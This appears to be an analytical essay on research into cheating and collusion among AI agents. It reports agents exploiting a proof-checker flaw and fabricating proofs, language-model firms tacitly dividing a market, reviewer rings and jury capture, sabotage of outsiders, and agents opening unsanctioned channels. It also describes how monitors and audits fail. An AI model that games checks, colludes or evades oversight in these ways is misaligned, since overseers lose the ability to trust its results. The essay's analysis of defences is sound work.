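In September 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported cheating that nobody had planted. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, and The Next Web, in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, describe their paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, in detail. The researchers gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematical statements to prove, ranging from simple problems to open conjectures. A program checked each proof. The agents could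 send private messages, post on a public board and read a shared library, to which the system automatically added every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems correctly. Then one of them found a flaw in the checker that let false proofs pass. Its false proofs went into the library, where other agents looking for useful techniques found them and worked out how to exploit the flaw. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

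According to Clark, 9% of the agents used the flaw without hesitation, 5% used it after first refusing, 24% refused and objected, and 62% never noticed it. The agents that changed their minds had seen false proofs pass without penalty, and some concluded that the threat in their instructions was a bluff. They were also falling behind, because each problem closed as soon as one agent submitted an accepted proof. One agent wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!"

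The objectors audited the library, warned others by private message and on the public board, and proposed repairs to the checker. Some stopped work in protest. Many sent complaints through a feedback channel that nobody was reading during the run. The agents also had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library, so their objections changed nothing. According to The Next Web, the researchers argue that closing the communication channels would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. The point about the audit is convincing, since agents found the false proofs in the same library through which they had spread. But agents also learned the method from the library, and some might not have found it themselves.

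The case shows that cheating can begin and spread among ordinary agents without anyone planting it, and that other agents may resist without being told to. It doesn't show which feature of the system was responsible, because the library, the race to submit first and the unread complaints were all present at once. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't show which of these features caused it.

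Vaid's experiments can separate some of them. Because the same cheat appeared with different labels, the difference in copying must come from the label. This supports the idea that automatic acceptance helped the false proofs spread. It may also explain why the objectors had little success, since every false proof was already in the library when they warned about it. But experiments with planted cheats can't show how often a first cheat appears in normal research.

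The rates of cheating in the two studies aren't comparable. Only 14% of the DeepMind agents cheated, but most of the others never noticed the flaw, and the agents could have solved at least 37 of the problems honestly. In Vaid's main experiments, the record contained the cheat and no honest program could pass. A direct test would give agents the same 71 problems and the same flawed checker, but keep each new proof out of the library until it passed a second check.

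## Collusion and the institutions meant to prevent it

Agents that collude depend on one another's cooperation, whereas agents that copy a cheat from a shared library all misbehave in the same way without needing it. Copying and collusion can look alike in a log, but they call for different remedies.

### Copying, tacit coordination and agreement

An agent is copying when it imitates a peer's training method after seeing it score well. The peer gains nothing from this and may never learn of it. Different labels in the shared record can reduce copying, as they did in Vaid's experiments.

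In tacit coordination, agents adjust to each other's behaviour without exchanging messages about it. Suppose agents A and B review each other's papers every week. A happens to write a lenient review, and B's next review is lenient too. When A is harsh, B is harsh in return. If both remember earlier rounds, they can learn that lenient reviews get lenient reviews in return, and weak papers pass even though neither agent proposed a trade.

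In an explicit agreement, A offers to approve B's paper if B approves A's, and B accepts. This leaves a message that someone could find. A protocol that blocks messages between A and B would prevent an explicit agreement but not a tacit one.

### Firms that divide a market

Evidence that language models can coordinate without exchanging messages comes mainly from simulated markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents that communicated only through their prices still set them above the competitive level.

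In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether rules can prevent such coordination. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two goods. In every round, each firm saw the market's recent history and its own notes, then decided how much of each good to make.

The set-up follows an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, and its figures show why firms might divide the market. The price of each good was 100 − Q/2, where Q was the two firms' combined output of that good. Each firm could make one good for 40 per unit and the other for 50. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other. The price is then about 63, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper good, it can sell 60 units at 70 and earn 1,800. Either firm could earn another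 200 in a single round by also selling 20 units of its rival's good, so the division lasts only if both forgo this gain.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran this market 90 times under each of three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, the firms' prompts included a ban on collusion. In the third, a program monitored output and issued warnings, fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and suspensions. It also showed the firms their current status every round and let them regain good standing.

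| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The complete division in the example would count as severe. The written ban had no consistent effect. On a scale from 0 to 4, average collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40 between two copies of Grok-4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 between two copies of GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models.

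Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with a simple condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is a firm's gain per round from colluding, p is the probability that the program detects and punishes the collusion, and S is the cost of the punishment. In the example, the gain is about 356. If the program catches the firms half the time, the punishment has to cost at least 711. S is zero for a written ban without a penalty.

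The program issued 427 fines and intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, so the firms usually adjusted after a warning or penalty rather than complying from the start. It also looked for some of the signs that the researchers used to measure collusion, which were how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each good's production was. Some firms may therefore have learned to stay below the thresholds. Because the status notices and fines came together, the experiment can't show how much the notices would have achieved alone.

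### From markets to research

The market results apply only partly to research. The firms were told to maximise profit and faced the same rival in every round, which made it easy to reward restraint and punish aggression. Research agents that compete for computing time may have similar incentives, but a protocol can change their reviewers from one paper to the next. The 50% figure therefore shows that severe collusion is possible without messages, but it is weak evidence of how often research agents would collude.

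Enforcement is also harder in research. In the simulated market, costs and prices determine how much competing firms should produce, so a program can measure how far they deviate from that amount. In peer review, nobody knows how many papers a panel of honest reviewers would accept, and a review that looks lenient may reflect a good paper.

Written rules may work better against individual cheating than against collusion. In *OPAL* (2026), coding agents rewrote formal mathematical proofs so that a computer could check them with less work. One agent replaced a proof with a placeholder, which took almost no work to check but proved nothing. Without rules against such tricks, 13 of 27 accepted results were fabricated, compared with 2 of 27 when the rules were advisory. Full enforcement produced no fabricated results, but only by definition, since a result counted as fabricated if the full set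 of checks would have rejected it. The agents worked on their own tasks, so obeying the rules did not require them to give up a beneficial arrangement with a partner.

### Reviewers who trade favours

Simulations of peer review are closer to research. At large conferences, reviewers often bid for the papers they want to review, which can let authors get allies assigned to their papers. In July 2026, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported signs that reviewers for its next conference had coordinated their bids.

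*CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a conference with 100 invented papers and 140 reviewers, all played by the same model. Ninety-two of the reviewers were also authors. The researchers ran the conference with honest reviewers, then ran it again after telling some of the authors to form rings of two or three that bid for one another's papers and favoured them in review. The papers, the reviewers' expertise and the assignment method stayed the same.

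| | Honest reviewers | About 18 colluders | About 47 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted papers that a ring partner reviewed | 28–30% | 72% | 77% |
| Average review score, out of 10 | 4.34 | 4.47 | 4.72 |
| Correlation between scores and quality | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Overlap with the 30 best papers | 23.0 | 22.3 | 22.9 |

Colluders scored their partners' papers about two points higher than honest reviewers of the same papers did. This raised the average score of a paper with a colluding reviewer by almost 0.9 points, but hardly changed which papers ranked highest overall. In a group of research agents, even a few undeserved acceptances could do more damage than these averages suggest, because other agents build on accepted results.

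The colluders got so many of the papers they wanted partly because the simulated conference gave bids more weight than expertise. The strongest bid added four points to a reviewer's match with a paper, while expertise added at most one. The agents were instructed to collude, so the experiment measures the effects of collusion and not how likely agents are to collude without being told to.

Zhou and colleagues found the rings hard to detect from bids alone, since honest experts also bid for papers in their field. One method found 16 of 18 colluders but flagged 89 reviewers. Another, which considered only the strongest bids, flagged about four reviewers, about three of them colluders.

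Random assignment avoids the need to detect rings. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, worked out how much it helps. Suppose a paper's author has m allies among the A − 1 other members of the group, and software picks R of these members at random as reviewers. The probability that at least one reviewer is an ally is

P = 1 − C(A − 1 − m, R) / C(A − 1, R)

The risk is never more than Rm/(A − 1), so it shrinks as the group grows. In simulations with 10,000 reviewers, a ring of 20 got 0.24% of its papers accepted through collusion. When the conference instead granted 30% of the ring's bids, the figure was 71%, and a larger pool of reviewers would not have reduced it.

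Random assignment of reviewers protects small research groups much less than large ones. If an agent in a group of nine has one ally and each paper gets two reviewers, the ally reviews the agent's paper 25% of the time. In a group of 100, the figure is 2%.

Occasional audits didn't deter dishonest reviews much either. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, software audited 1% of dishonest reviews and barred the reviewer from submitting for two rounds. An agent had about 0.3 papers accepted per round, so it lost about 0.6 papers if banned, and the expected penalty for one dishonest review was 0.006 papers. A favourable review changed the decision in about 31% of cases, so it gained the ring about 0.31 papers on average. For the expected penalty to exceed this gain, audits would have to catch more than half of the dishonest reviews.

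Most of these simulated agents followed numerical rules, but Li and colleagues also ran a smaller version with language models. Fifty agents, including two rings of five, could boost a partner's paper or mark down a rival's. Ring members boosted their partners in at least 83% of cases. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, they sabotaged outsiders 75% of the time, compared with 12% for other reviewers. With Qwen3.7-Flash, the rates were 30% and 13%.

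This is partly rational. When an outsider's paper drops out, any of the ring's papers might take its place, so a ring of five gains five times as much from sabotage as a single agent. But when the researchers told ring members to count only their own papers, DeepSeek's members still sabotaged outsiders in 39% of cases and Qwen's in 26%. Group membership alone seems to make some models less fair to outsiders. Designers who divide agents into competing laboratories could see the same effect without an agreement to collude.

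### Juries of agents

In Google DeepMind's original cheating case, agents that found false proofs had no way to remove them. A follow-up paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern* (2026), tested what happens when agents can impose sanctions. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reports that the researchers again gave 100 agents 71 mathematical statements to prove. Most agents ran on Gemini 4 models, and the study included more than 200 runs under 37 conditions.

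Without a means of governance, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent. When agents had one, they retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without punishing any honest agents, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another. When a dishonest bloc made up about half the population, it took over juries of peers and used them to expel honest agents. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted this better.

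Larger juries protect against a bloc only if it makes up less than half of the population. Suppose software picks five jurors at random and they decide by majority. A bloc with 30% of the population controls 16% of such juries, and only 5% of juries with fifteen members. But a bloc with 50% controls half of all juries with an odd number of members, whatever their size. Each honest agent it expels then increases its share of the next jury pool.

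A designated jury prevents the bloc from gaining seats in this way, but somebody has to choose jurors that will remain honest. Juries can also judge formal proofs more easily than most research, because a false proof contains an error that an honest juror can point to. They would find it harder to agree on whether an agent had misinterpreted an experiment or merely disagreed with its peers.

### Remedies in the protocol

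Research City prevents applicants for computing time from exchanging messages with its judges, which removes the easiest way to arrange a favour. But Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared this design with one that allows messages, and they accept that agents might collude without messages, as the firms in the simulated market did. The ban also stops applicants from correcting a judge who has misunderstood their proposal. In several incidents in 2026, agents set up channels that nobody had given them, so a fixed interface may not be the only way they communicate. Clark treats this as a reason to give agents a shared channel that people can observe.

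Independent scoring keeps judges from influencing one another, but it doesn't stop a judge from granting a favour. The colluding reviewers in CABAL did this even though each reviewer scored papers separately. A protocol can limit the damage through the way it combines scores. If honest reviewers would give a paper 4, 5 and 5, and a colluder turns one 5 into a 7, the average rises from 4.7 to 5.3 but the median stays at 5. Li and colleagues tested a similar rule that dropped the highest and lowest scores. In groups of 50, it removed 31% of a colluding ring's advantage.

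The market experiment gives little reason to expect that choosing reviewers from different model families would prevent collusion. Without rules, pairs of different models averaged 3.2 on the collusion scale, compared with 3.0 for pairs of the same model. The models were acting as firms rather than reviewers, and there were only three pairs of each kind. Li and colleagues tested two model families and found that ring members favoured their partners in both, but they didn't mix the families in one conference.

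Logs that agents can't alter preserve evidence if the entries are genuine. *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (2026) tested a clinical system in which one agent had been compromised. With a standard design, the audit log recorded forged actions as genuine, and the researchers had to strengthen the system that passed messages between agents. A permanent log can also help agents challenge one another. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) follows a claim on a public ledger that agents could add to but not alter. The claim's original test was too vague to carry out, and three challenges from other agents led to four versions of the claim in three days. This is a single case of correcting a claim, and it provides little evidence about whether a log deters collusion. In the market experiment, the enforced rules included a permanent log, but the researchers didn't test the log without the penalties.

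Readable records are useful only if someone notices what is in them. *Symposium* (2026) describes a framework that keeps a permanent history of agents' analyses, data and discussions for a research community to review. People could use this history to investigate a suspicious result, but they can't read all of it, and having other agents read it may not help. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) cites work by Kaushik and colleagues in which overseeing agents failed to flag collusion in public channels.

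Software could narrow the search by flagging pairs of agents that repeatedly favour each other. Li and colleagues included such a check in simulations where agents chose their own allies. It flagged about 324 pairs per run, but the quality of accepted papers did not recover. Limiting the number of allies worked much better. In groups of 100, a limit of five allies kept the loss of quality to 0.6%, compared with 35% without a limit. A real protocol can't count secret alliances, but it could limit how often the same two agents review each other's work.
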